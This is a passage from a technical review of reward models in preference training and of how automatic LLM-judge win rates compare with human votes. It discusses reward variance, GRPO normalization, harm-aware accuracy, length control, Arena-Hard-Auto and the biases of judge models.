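The constant depends on the size of the increase, the length of the answers, the KL penalty and the network. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the one used in training, however accurate the reward model is. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps. The bound gives only a minimum time, so a high variance doesn't guarantee fast training.

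Razin and colleagues also proved that, for policies with a separate logit for each answer, a reward model that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly can work better than one that ranks every pair correctly. The accurate model's scores can be so close together that training takes arbitrarily long. The inaccurate model gives one good answer a high score and gives the others low scores in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, it ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly, yet training finds the good answer quickly if the policy already writes it fairly often.

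### A perfectly accurate reward that trains slowly

These are extreme cases, so Razin and colleagues also ran ordinary training. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the simulated true reward, and trained five other reward models on pairs of responses that ArmoRM had labeled. The five differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. They also made a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. The table omits two of the five reward models. All the rewards are on the same overall scale.

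| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half of the prompts | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the shrunken reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For roughly the first pass through the prompts, training on an imperfect reward model raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could start to reverse.

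Early in training, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's answers correlated at −0.28. But these correlations came from only six reward models, one of which was the artificial reward with perfect accuracy but almost no signal on half of the prompts. In four other versions of the experiment, with a smaller policy, variance correlated with the rise in true reward at only 0.26 to 0.41. Variance was a better predictor of how fast the reward used in training would rise, as the theory implies. In all five versions, averaging variance with accuracy predicted the true reward better than variance alone.

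High variance alone doesn't make a reward model good for training. Razin and colleagues compared RM-Gemma-2B, a public reward model, with three others on six starting policies. It had the highest variance on all six, and its own score rose the most during training. But it was also the least accurate on the policies' answers, and the true reward rose the least for four policies and second least for the other two.

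### Does rescaling the rewards help?

Razin and colleagues tried to magnify the small differences between rewards by multiplying all rewards by the same number, but the pattern didn't change. Adam, the usual optimiser, already adjusts the size of each update, but only for a whole batch of prompts at once. According to the 2023 paper, prompts with low variance still contribute very little compared with the others.

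GRPO rescales each group of answers to a prompt separately, replacing each reward with

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. GRPO normalizes the rewards within each group, so both groups get advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

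GRPO solves part of the problem, because multiplying all of a prompt's rewards by 0.001 leaves the advantages practically unchanged. The shrunken reward should therefore train about as well as ArmoRM under GRPO. Razin and colleagues didn't test this, because their GRPO runs used only public reward models.

But rescaling magnifies errors along with real differences. Suppose a reward model's scores include random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the real differences in quality have a standard deviation of 0.5, errors account for 1% of the variance in the scores. If the real differences also have a standard deviation of 0.05, errors account for half the variance, yet GRPO makes equally large updates. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result, that the minimum noise in GRPO's gradient doubles when the reward variance halves, other things being equal.

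Some researchers therefore leave out the division when they use learned rewards. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did so in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* when training with Athene 8B, one of the more successful reward models in the Arena study. Training without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak in a comparison in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. Common reward models for image generators give similar images nearly equal scores, so the standard deviation is small. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) argues that dividing by it makes the generator optimize for meaningless differences, so scores rise while the images get worse.

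The division is more useful when small differences are real. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) proves that it can speed up training under certain assumptions. In tests on maths problems, the clearest gains came in the middle of training. The division can't help when every answer in a group gets the same reward, because all the advantages are zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, note that a variant called DAPO discards such groups.

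GRPO can therefore help when differences in reward are small but reliable, but not when they are mostly noise. Developers can also change the policy instead of the reward, by first training it on example answers. In the 2023 paper, examples for as few as 1% of the prompts were sometimes enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached with examples for all of them.

### An error that speeds up training

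An accurate reward can also slow training by drawing the policy towards mediocre answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the policy's average reward is 0.26. The last two columns apply the update rule from above, first with the true rewards and then with the mediocre answer wrongly scored as 0.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Change in logit, true rewards | Change in logit, mediocre answer scored 0 |
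|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1% | 1 | +0.0074 | +0.0099 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.5 | +0.12 | −0.005 |
| Bad | 49% | 0 | −0.127 | −0.0049 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre answer's logit grows about 16 times as fast as the good one's, mainly because the policy produces the mediocre answer 50 times as often. If we keep applying the rule in small steps, the mediocre answer's rising probability pushes the good answer's down from 1% to about 0.3% before it recovers.

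Scoring the mediocre answer 0 wrongly rates it no better than a bad one. But with this error, only the good answer's logit grows, and the good answer reaches 90% probability in about a tenth of the time.

The error is harmful if training is short. Training on the true rewards soon raises the average true reward to nearly 0.5 by replacing bad answers with mediocre ones, while training on the wrong score leaves it near 0.26 until the good answer becomes common. Real training also relies on sampled answers. If the policy writes eight answers per prompt, about 92% of these groups won't include the good one. With the wrong score, every answer in those groups gets 0, so the policy learns nothing from them.

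Shang and colleagues proved that a mediocre answer can cause an arbitrarily long delay if the good answer is rare enough at the start. If p is the good answer's starting probability, the time needed with the true reward grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) as p shrinks, while the time needed with the erroneous reward grows no faster than 1/p. The guaranteed ratio between these times grows slowly, increasing by a factor of less than three when the good answer becomes a million times rarer.

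In the example, the variance starts higher with the true rewards (0.067) than with the error (0.01), so low variance at the start doesn't explain the delay. But with the true rewards, the variance later falls to about 0.002, when nearly all the policy's answers are mediocre and get the same score.

The proof treats the answers as unrelated, which they aren't in a real network. If the good and mediocre answers have similar internal representations, learning the mediocre one can help the policy reach the good one. Giving the mediocre answer a low score could then do harm.

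### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues sort errors by their effect on the true reward during training. The example illustrates each kind.

| Error | Kind | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The bad answer scores higher than the good one | Harmful | The policy can learn to write the bad answer. |
| The bad answer scores 0.6 | Harmful | Its score is above the average, now 0.55, so the policy moves towards it and can get stuck there. |
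| The bad answer scores 0.1 | Benign | Its score is still below the average, so it keeps losing probability. |
| An answer that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Benign | The error has almost no influence on the updates. |
| The mediocre answer scores 0 | Beneficial | The policy moves directly towards the good answer. |

The proof guarantees that an error on a rare answer is benign only for a limited amount of training. The longer training lasts, the rarer the answer has to be, so a rare bad answer with a very high score could still eventually dominate the model's output.

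Shang and colleagues tested the effect of giving credit to mediocre answers, using rewards that a program can check. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two formatting rules each. One reward gave half a point for each rule the answer followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one rule was much easier for the starting model, half points could lead the policy to learn only that rule. With the stricter reward, the policy learned both rules in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. With other pairs of rules, half points worked and the stricter reward sometimes failed. Withholding credit from mediocre answers can therefore help or hurt, and GRPO's rescaling doesn't prevent a policy from getting stuck on them.

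### Harm-aware accuracy

Nobody can sort a real reward model's errors perfectly without knowing the true reward. But some are unlikely to do harm, because the rejected answer's score is too low to attract the policy. Harm-aware accuracy forgives these errors. It counts a preference pair as correct if

r(rejected) < max(r(chosen), V̄)

where V̄ is the average score that the reward model gives to the policy's own answers to that prompt. Shang and colleagues estimated it from ten samples. Suppose the chosen answer scores 2, the rejected answer 3, and the policy's own answers 4 on average. Plain accuracy counts this as an error, while harm-aware accuracy doesn't.

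They tested both measures with the thirteen reward models on four starting policies. ArmoRM was again the simulated true reward, used to label the pairs and score the trained policies. The table is based on their published averages over three training runs. The last two columns show, for each measure, how much of the best available improvement a developer would lose by choosing the reward model that scores highest on it.

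| Starting policy | Rank correlation, plain | Rank correlation, harm-aware | Loss, plain | Loss, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | just under 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy was clearly better for the two Llama policies, where it ranked the best reward model first. For OLMo, the reward model it ranked first was worse than the one plain accuracy ranked first. For Qwen, the two measures were almost identical, because the starting model's answers scored so low that there were hardly any errors to discount. With thirteen reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant, and none came close. Both measures did even worse on answers from RewardBench 2, where they correlated negatively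 with the improvement.

### The same reward with a different policy

One of the thirteen reward models, InternLM2 1.8B, was the best for OLMo and the worst for the other three policies. Training with it raised the true reward of the 3-billion-parameter Llama policy by 0.22 but lowered that of the 1-billion-parameter one by 1.9. GPT-4 preferred the larger Llama policy to its starting model in 70% of comparisons after training, and the smaller one in 0.9%. The reward model's plain accuracy, which does not depend on the policy, was 82.8% in both cases. Harm-aware accuracy does depend on the policy, but it did not predict this failure either. It was 85.0% for the smaller Llama policy and 85.4% for OLMo.

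Some models also gain much more from random rewards than others. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a maths test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that Qwen had already seen many of the test problems. A developer who tested a reward only on Qwen could therefore conclude that a useless reward worked.

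The training method matters too. For best-of-N, a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice, however small the differences between its scores. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared three types of reward model, using a simulated true reward to measure the results. All three did about equally well with best-of-N, but two of them soon made the policy worse under PPO.

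A reward model's usefulness therefore depends on the starting policy and training method as well as the reward, and a validation result for one combination may not hold for another. Agreement with people still matters. At the same level of true reward, Razin and colleagues' policies typically stayed closer to the reference model when trained with more accurate reward models, and accurate rewards are usually harder to exploit. Beneficial errors are also a special case, and a developer can't rely on a reward model to make them in the right places.

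Before training, a developer can sample several answers per prompt from the actual starting policy and check how far apart the reward model scores them. This needs no human labels, but it can't show whether the differences in score reflect differences in quality. People would have to compare some of the same answers to check that, and these experiments used models in place of human judges.

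## How closely do automatic win rates match human votes?

Many of the experiments described so far used a language model to judge which policy wrote better answers. Their conclusions apply to human preferences only if a win rate is a sensible measure of quality and the judge model's win rates are close to human ones.

### The case for win rates

Zhang and Ranganath argue from two conditions that a win rate is the only evaluation that makes sense when you have only preference data.

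The first condition, preference-consistency, applies when there is one prompt and the model and its opponent can each give only one answer. The model's score must then rise with the probability that people prefer its answer. The second condition, prevalence-consistency, is that answers count in proportion to how often the model writes them. If a model behaves like model A 70% of the time and like model B the other 30%, its score must be 0.7 times model A's score plus 0.3 times model B's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of the opponent's answers.

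Zhang and Ranganath proved that an evaluation meets both conditions only if it has the form

score = average of h(probability that people prefer the model's answer to the opponent's)

The average is over the prompts, the model's answers and the opponent's answers, and h can be any increasing function. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate. In outline, the proof uses prevalence-consistency to break every evaluation down into cases with one prompt and one answer each, then uses preference-consistency to determine the score of each case.

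Reward accuracy fails the prevalence condition because it gives every pair in a dataset the same weight, even if the model would almost never write either answer. The theorem doesn't count against tests that use other information, such as whether an answer is factually correct.

### How the opponent can change the ranking

The theorem does not specify the prompts, the opponent or h, and each can change which model ranks higher. Suppose Bradley-Terry holds, model P always writes answers with a reward of 0, and model Q writes answers with a reward of 2 half the time and −2 otherwise.

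| Reward of the opponent's answers | Win rate of P | Win rate of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 14% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −3 | 95% | 86% |

Although the erratic and steady models have equal average rewards, the erratic one looks better against a strong opponent and the steady one against a weak opponent. Zhang and Ranganath show that under Bradley-Terry the same policy is best against every opponent, but this result doesn't help much when comparing two imperfect policies.

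If Bradley-Terry doesn't hold, preferences can also form a cycle. Imagine three equal groups of voters who rank three models as follows:

- Group 1: A, then B, then C
- Group 2: B, then C, then A
- Group 3: C, then A, then B

Even when every voter is consistent, model A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, each with 67% of the votes. A benchmark that uses A as the fixed opponent then gives C a win rate of 67% and B a win rate of 33%, so it ranks C above B, although B beats C in a direct comparison. Using B or C as the fixed opponent also reverses the order that a direct vote would give the other two models.

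All of this applies to human win rates. An automatic win rate adds the judge model as another possible source of error.

### Early checks of GPT-4's verdicts

The comparison of DPO with PPO in the first section comes from the DPO paper's human study of its judge. The full study compared three summarisers with the same opponent, a PPO summariser that always picked its most probable next token. All of them were variants of the same language model. GPT-4 judged the summaries twice, once with simple instructions and once with instructions that also asked which summary was more concise.

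| Summariser | Human responses | Human win rate | GPT-4, simple | GPT-4, with conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 272 | 58% | 47% | 54% |
| Trained only to imitate example summaries | 122 | 43% | 27% | 32% |
| PPO with more random sampling | 199 | 17% | 13% | 12% |

Under both sets of instructions, GPT-4 ranked the three summarisers in the same order as people did. But its win rates were always lower than the human ones, by 4 to 16 points, and with the simple instructions it preferred the PPO opponent to DPO, the reverse of the human result. The human win rates have margins of error of 5 to 9 points, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

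In the DPO comparison, GPT-4 agreed with people on single summaries 70% of the time with the simple instructions and 67% with the others, while people agreed with each other 65% of the time. Choosing instructions by this measure would have favoured the simple ones, even though they gave a less accurate win rate. A judge can match more individual votes and still have a less accurate win rate if its errors mostly favour one side.

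Researchers still cite GPT-4's higher agreement with people on MT-Bench (85% without ties). *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), for example, cites it in a test of judges for an AI dental hygiene coach. But the result is from 2023 and covers general chat, and agreement was only about 70% when the models being compared were closely matched.

AlpacaEval's developers checked their judge against 20,000 human annotations, according to *RainbowPO* (2024). They randomised the order of the two answers but didn't correct for length, because people in their data also tended to prefer longer answers. The lack of a length correction became a problem once AlpacaEval was a public leaderboard, because model developers could raise their win rates by making answers longer, probably well beyond the point where people preferred the extra length.

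### How length control works

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tried to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the opponent's. They describe the judge's verdict on each prompt with a logistic regression:

P(model wins) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(length difference / standard deviation) + ψ · γ)

Here θ is the model's quality relative to the opponent, and φ is the effect of length on the judge when it compares these two models. The tanh function levels off as the length difference grows, so each extra paragraph matters less than the one before. In the last term, γ measures how difficult the prompt is for the opponent, and ψ measures how much that difficulty affects this model's chance of winning.

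The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate γ for each of the 805 prompts from the verdicts on all the models on the leaderboard.
2. Keep those values fixed, and fit θ, φ and ψ to the verdicts on one model. Because each model has its own fit, adding a new model doesn't change the old scores.
3. Set the length term to zero, calculate the model's chance of winning on each prompt, and average the results.

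Suppose θ is −0.4, φ is 1, the prompt term is zero, and the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the raw win rate is σ(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. The corrected win rate, which leaves out the length term, is σ(−0.4), or 40%. If the answers were two standard deviations longer, the raw win rate would rise only to 64%, and the corrected one would still be 40%.

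The fit also penalizes large values of φ. Without this penalty, a developer could cut answers short wherever the model was doing badly, and the regression would attribute the losses to length.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told the same models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. They compared each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo under its normal instructions.

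| Model | Raw win rate: concise, normal, detailed | Length-controlled: concise, normal, detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9%, 50.0%, 64.3% | 41.9%, 50.0%, 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4%, 15.8%, 23.2% | 21.6%, 30.2%, 33.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4%, 9.2%, 12.8% | 15.8%, 19.3%, 22.0% |

The correction works very well for GPT-4 Turbo. For the older GPT-4, it only shrinks the gap between concise and detailed answers from 13.8 to 12.2 points, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo the gap grows slightly. Dubois and colleagues report a large overall improvement because they measure the variation relative to each model's average score, and the correction raised most of those averages. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a model told to be concise may leave out something useful.

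Length control also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The p-value for this improvement was 0.07, so it could be due to chance.

### Arena-Hard-Auto

Many benchmark prompts are too easy to show which of two strong models is better. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard-Auto from harder ones. They sorted 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts into about 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo check each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for problem-solving. From the topics that scored well, they picked 250 at random and took two prompts from each. GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to these 500 prompts with those of an older GPT-4, judging each pair twice, once in each order.

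The test of the benchmark covered 20 models that had many human votes on Chatbot Arena. Besides rank correlation, it measured separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap.

| | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with Arena (Spearman) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Rank correlation with Arena (Kendall) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
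| Separability | 87% | 83% | 23% |

The Spearman correlations are nearly the same, but MT-Bench could separate fewer than a quarter of the model pairs. Kendall's correlation is easier to interpret because it depends on how many pairs are ordered differently from the human ranking. With 190 pairs, a Kendall correlation of 0.80 means about 19 were ordered differently.

The paper's best-known figure, 98.6% agreement with human rankings, comes from a version that adjusts both the benchmark scores and the Arena votes for style and compares them only on Arena's harder English prompts. In that comparison, the Spearman correlation was 0.986 and about six of the 190 pairs were in a different order.

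Li and colleagues also report 98.6% "confidence agreement", which scores each pair of models 1 if the benchmark and the votes confidently favour the same model, −1 if they confidently disagree, and 0 if either is unsure. By that definition, the average over all pairs couldn't be higher than the benchmark's separability, which was 86.8%. The published figure must therefore leave out some pairs, probably those that neither the benchmark nor the human votes could separate.

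The choice of judge made a large difference. With the same prompts and answers, the Spearman correlation with Arena was 0.95 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.77 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 for Llama 3 70B. The choice of prompts also made a large difference. When Li and colleagues applied their selection method to another collection of user conversations, the 250 selected prompts gave a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.46 for 250 random prompts from the same collection.

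### What does a correlation of 0.98 leave open?

If a benchmark sorts 38 models into the right groups of four, from best to worst, but reverses the order within every group, including the last group of two, its Spearman correlation with the true ranking is still 0.98. A correlation this high therefore shows that a benchmark distinguishes strong models from weak ones, but not that it orders neighbouring models correctly.

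In papers, researchers mostly need to detect small differences between models. When Yang and colleagues added a margin to DPO, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 25.1% to 26.6%. With 805 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of up to about 3 points, not counting error in the judge or variation between training runs. Two variants of one model usually write in a similar style, which should cancel some of the judge's biases. But preference training often changes length and tone, and then the biases don't cancel.

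The correlations have also fallen since the benchmarks came out. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) compared several benchmarks with Arena's style-controlled ranking of 23 models from April 2025. The correlation was 0.91 for Arena-Hard and 0.75 for length-controlled AlpacaEval, no better than the 0.76 for AlpacaEval without length control. IFEval, which uses a program instead of a judge model to check whether answers follow precise instructions, reached 0.92. Liu and colleagues suggest that the newer, stronger models are harder to rank.

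In their published scores, the correlation drops to about 0.62 for Arena-Hard and 0.34 for length-controlled AlpacaEval when only the 12 models that ranked highest on Arena are included. Twelve models give only a rough estimate, but a drop like this is expected when the range is restricted. Even these 12 were far from close variants, since they ranked from 10th to 58th on Arena.

Arena, the organisation that runs Chatbot Arena, rejected a claim about its leaderboard because the experiment behind the claim used Arena-Hard, which Arena called "not representative of Chatbot Arena". The number of human votes has grown from about a million at the time of Li and colleagues' study to more than 82 million by June 2026, according to Arena (2026). More votes make the human ranking more precise, but they don't make an automatic benchmark match it any better.

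### Ranking models by how well they judge

Liu and colleagues also proposed AlignEval, which scores a model on its judgments of other models' answers rather than on its own answers. The score is how often the model agrees with a trusted judge.

This makes sense only if good judges are also good writers. To test that, the researchers ranked 15 models as judges and as writers, with GPT-4o as the standard for both. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 on Arena-Hard prompts and 0.84 on AlpacaEval prompts. These figures exclude the more than half of comparisons in which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. With those comparisons included, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.74. The correlations were also generally lower with a weaker model as the standard.

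The finished AlignEval benchmark has 2,671 pairs of answers to Arena-Hard prompts, with verdicts from either GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across the 23 models, its correlation with the Arena ranking was 0.86 with GPT-4o's verdicts and 0.89 with Claude's. Averaging each model's ranks on AlignEval and IFEval raised the correlation to 0.95, but averaging Arena-Hard with IFEval did just as well, and IFEval alone reached 0.92. AlignEval's main advantage is therefore cost, since scoring a new model requires no more verdicts from GPT-4o or Claude, while a run of Arena-Hard costs about $20.

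The correlation with Arena was slightly lower, at 0.81, when Liu and colleagues used human labels as the standard, scoring the models on HelpSteer3 pairs with a strong human preference. They suggest this is because the prompts in that dataset are less carefully chosen.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that developers could easily game AlignEval by training a model to judge well without improving its answers. It's also a doubtful way to compare two variants of one model. The link between judging and writing holds across models of very different ability, but a round of DPO might improve one skill without the other.

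### Current judges and human votes on the same answers

Comparing a benchmark with the Arena ranking doesn't isolate how the judge's preferences differ from people's, because the judge and people also see different prompts and answers. Two studies from November 2026 avoid this problem by having current models judge the same pairs of answers that people voted on.

*DSArena* (2026) covers AI agents that analyse a user's data and write a report. Its website collected 2,038 human votes comparing 12 language models, and three judge models then evaluated 500 of those comparisons. Each judge agreed with the human vote 66% or 67% of the time. The judges' rankings of the 12 models had correlations of only 0.46 to 0.64 with the ranking based on human votes in the same 500 comparisons.

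Some of this disagreement is noise, since each model appeared in only about 83 of the 500 comparisons. With 12 models, even a correlation of 0.64 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. But people and the judges also differed systematically. People chose the report with more figures 70% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for the judges. In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges picked the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these cases, and people picked it in 41%. Because the judges themselves decided which report was more correct, this is stronger evidence of a difference in priorities than of mistakes by people.

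Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, used 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes on nine strong models from five developers. Five judge models compared each pair of answers in both orders, and a judge's verdict counted as a tie if it changed with the order. Before collecting these verdicts, Han and Kim registered their hypotheses, including one that the judges would mostly rank the models as people had, even if they often disagreed with individual votes. The human votes showed a clear winner for 23 pairs of models. The last column of the table shows how many of these pairs also had a clear winner according to each judge, and how often the two winners matched.

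| Judge | Agreement with single votes (kappa) | Model pairs ranked differently from people, out of 36 | Clear winners that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 | 7 of 14 |

The hypothesis failed because the ranking depended heavily on the judge. The low kappas overstate the disagreement a little. Han and Kim left out human votes for a tie, so every tie a judge declared (12% to 22% of its verdicts) counted as a disagreement. Each comparison also had only one human vote, and a single voter can be careless or have unusual tastes.

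The larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the small, cheap Haiku did. They may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than voters do, as the judges in *DSArena* seemed to, but Han and Kim didn't test this. They also can't tell whether Luna generally matches human voters poorly, because they ran it with its reasoning turned off.

Using either of the two best judges, Flash-Lite and Haiku, would save human labour. Each needed only 25 verdicts to identify the human favourite reliably in 22 of the 23 pairs, while eight of those pairs took 50 or more human votes. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Luna failed to identify the favourite reliably in 16 pairs, Opus in eight and Sonnet in six.

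Researchers without human votes often check a result by repeating it with a judge from another company. Han and Kim found that this removed most of Luna's mistakes. When Luna and Haiku had to agree on a clear winner, seven of their eight conclusions were right, but they reached no conclusion on the other 15 pairs. Requiring Flash-Lite and Haiku to agree changed nothing, because both were wrong about the same pair. A researcher who sees two judges agree can't tell whether the check has removed mistakes or missed one that both judges share. Han and Kim suggest collecting a small set of human votes on the task being studied to find out which judge to trust.

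## How can a win rate rise when people do not prefer the answers?

Training can raise the win rate by making answers longer or neater if the judge model favours those traits more than people do. The win rate can also be too high if the judge labelled the training data. Even with a fair judge, a developer can get a false gain by testing many variants and reporting the best.

### The order of the answers

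Many judge models favour whichever answer comes first. Suppose a judge picks the first answer on 30% of pairs regardless of quality, and decides the rest as people would. If people like two models equally, the one whose answer always comes first gets a win rate of 65%. Putting the answers in random order brings this back to 50%, but it also shrinks real differences, so a model that people prefer 60% of the time would get a win rate of 57%.

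In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 judge models compare the MT-Bench answer pairs in both orders. If order had no effect, the answer shown first would win 50% of the time. Its win rate differed from that by 0.2 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 8.3 with GPT-5.4 and 19.2 with Qwen 3 8B. Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't expose this bias, because Qwen 3 8B nearly always gave the same verdict again.

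Some judges favour the second answer instead. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs of summaries on which the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict, and in 87% of them it chose the second summary both times. A judge could also favour the first answer on some pairs and the second on others, and so choose each position about half the time overall. Counting how often the winner changes when the answers swap places would reveal this. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), when the judges had to pick a winner, it changed on 24% of pairs with GPT-OSS-120b and 53% with DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

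Position bias appears mostly on close pairs, according to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which used texts that people had already ranked. Two versions of one model often write similar answers, so comparisons between them are especially prone to this bias.

Testing a judge on identical answers can miss position bias. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) let judges call a tie on such pairs and found almost no preference for either position. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), the judges called every identical pair a tie, but the order of the answers affected their verdicts when one of the two displayed citations.

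The usual correction is to have the judge compare the answers in both orders and to count a tie if the winner changes. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, this raised the agreement of Soumik's five judges with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points. It lowered their accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the worse one is superficially appealing. One answer in each LLMBar pair is better, so a tie counts as a mistake. Ties harm a win rate less, since each model gets half a win.

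### Length and formatting

Swapping the answers can't remove a preference for something in the answers themselves. Soumik tested for this with pairs of answers built to differ in one respect. In one set, Gemini 2.5 Flash had padded an answer to almost three times its length without adding facts. In another, both answers had the same content, but one used markdown and the other plain prose. The table converts the published bias scores into win rates, counting a tie as half a win.

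| Judge | Win rate of the padded answer | Win rate of the markdown answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 84% |

With only 50 padded pairs, differences of a few points mean little. But with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, a model could win nearly nine times out of ten just by formatting the same content.

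People seem to care less about markdown than the model judges do. Two people judged 30 of the pairs and chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. With so few pairs, the gap between 57% and 73% may be due to chance, but 97% is clearly higher than the human figure.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares judges with human annotators in several languages. When the annotators called a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them 1.9 points less.

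Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges on MT-Bench. But a plain correlation can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B showed hardly any correlation in that study, yet both clearly favoured padded answers in Soumik's test.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, the best-known warning about style, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judges to rate answers to the Arena-Hard prompts on five criteria as well as overall. GPT-4 models were the usual judges at the time. Averaged over four judges, the evaluated models' style scores correlated at 0.999 with their overall scores, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts, because a judge that has already picked a winner may rate its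 style higher too.

Feuer and colleagues also altered one model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing an important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%, compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. People would probably dislike the sarcasm too, but the small penalty for errors is worrying. Human votes may not be much better in this respect. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.40 and 0.51 with two benchmarks that have fixed correct answers, while Chatbot Arena's human rankings correlated at 0.68 and 0.65.

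AlpacaEval's length control doesn't adjust for formatting. Asking the judge to reason step by step before deciding helps somewhat. In Soumik's test, it lowered the win rate of the markdown answers from 88% to 80% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 84% to about 75% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Soumik also combined this reasoning with a list of criteria and swapped the order of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, the largest improvement of any judge, but its preference for markdown grew slightly.

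### A judge's own family of models

It's hard to tell whether a judge favours its own answers unfairly, because they may be better. Some studies therefore look only at cases where the judge's own answer is worse. Even then, the judge may choose its own answer because the question is too difficult for it to identify the right one correctly.

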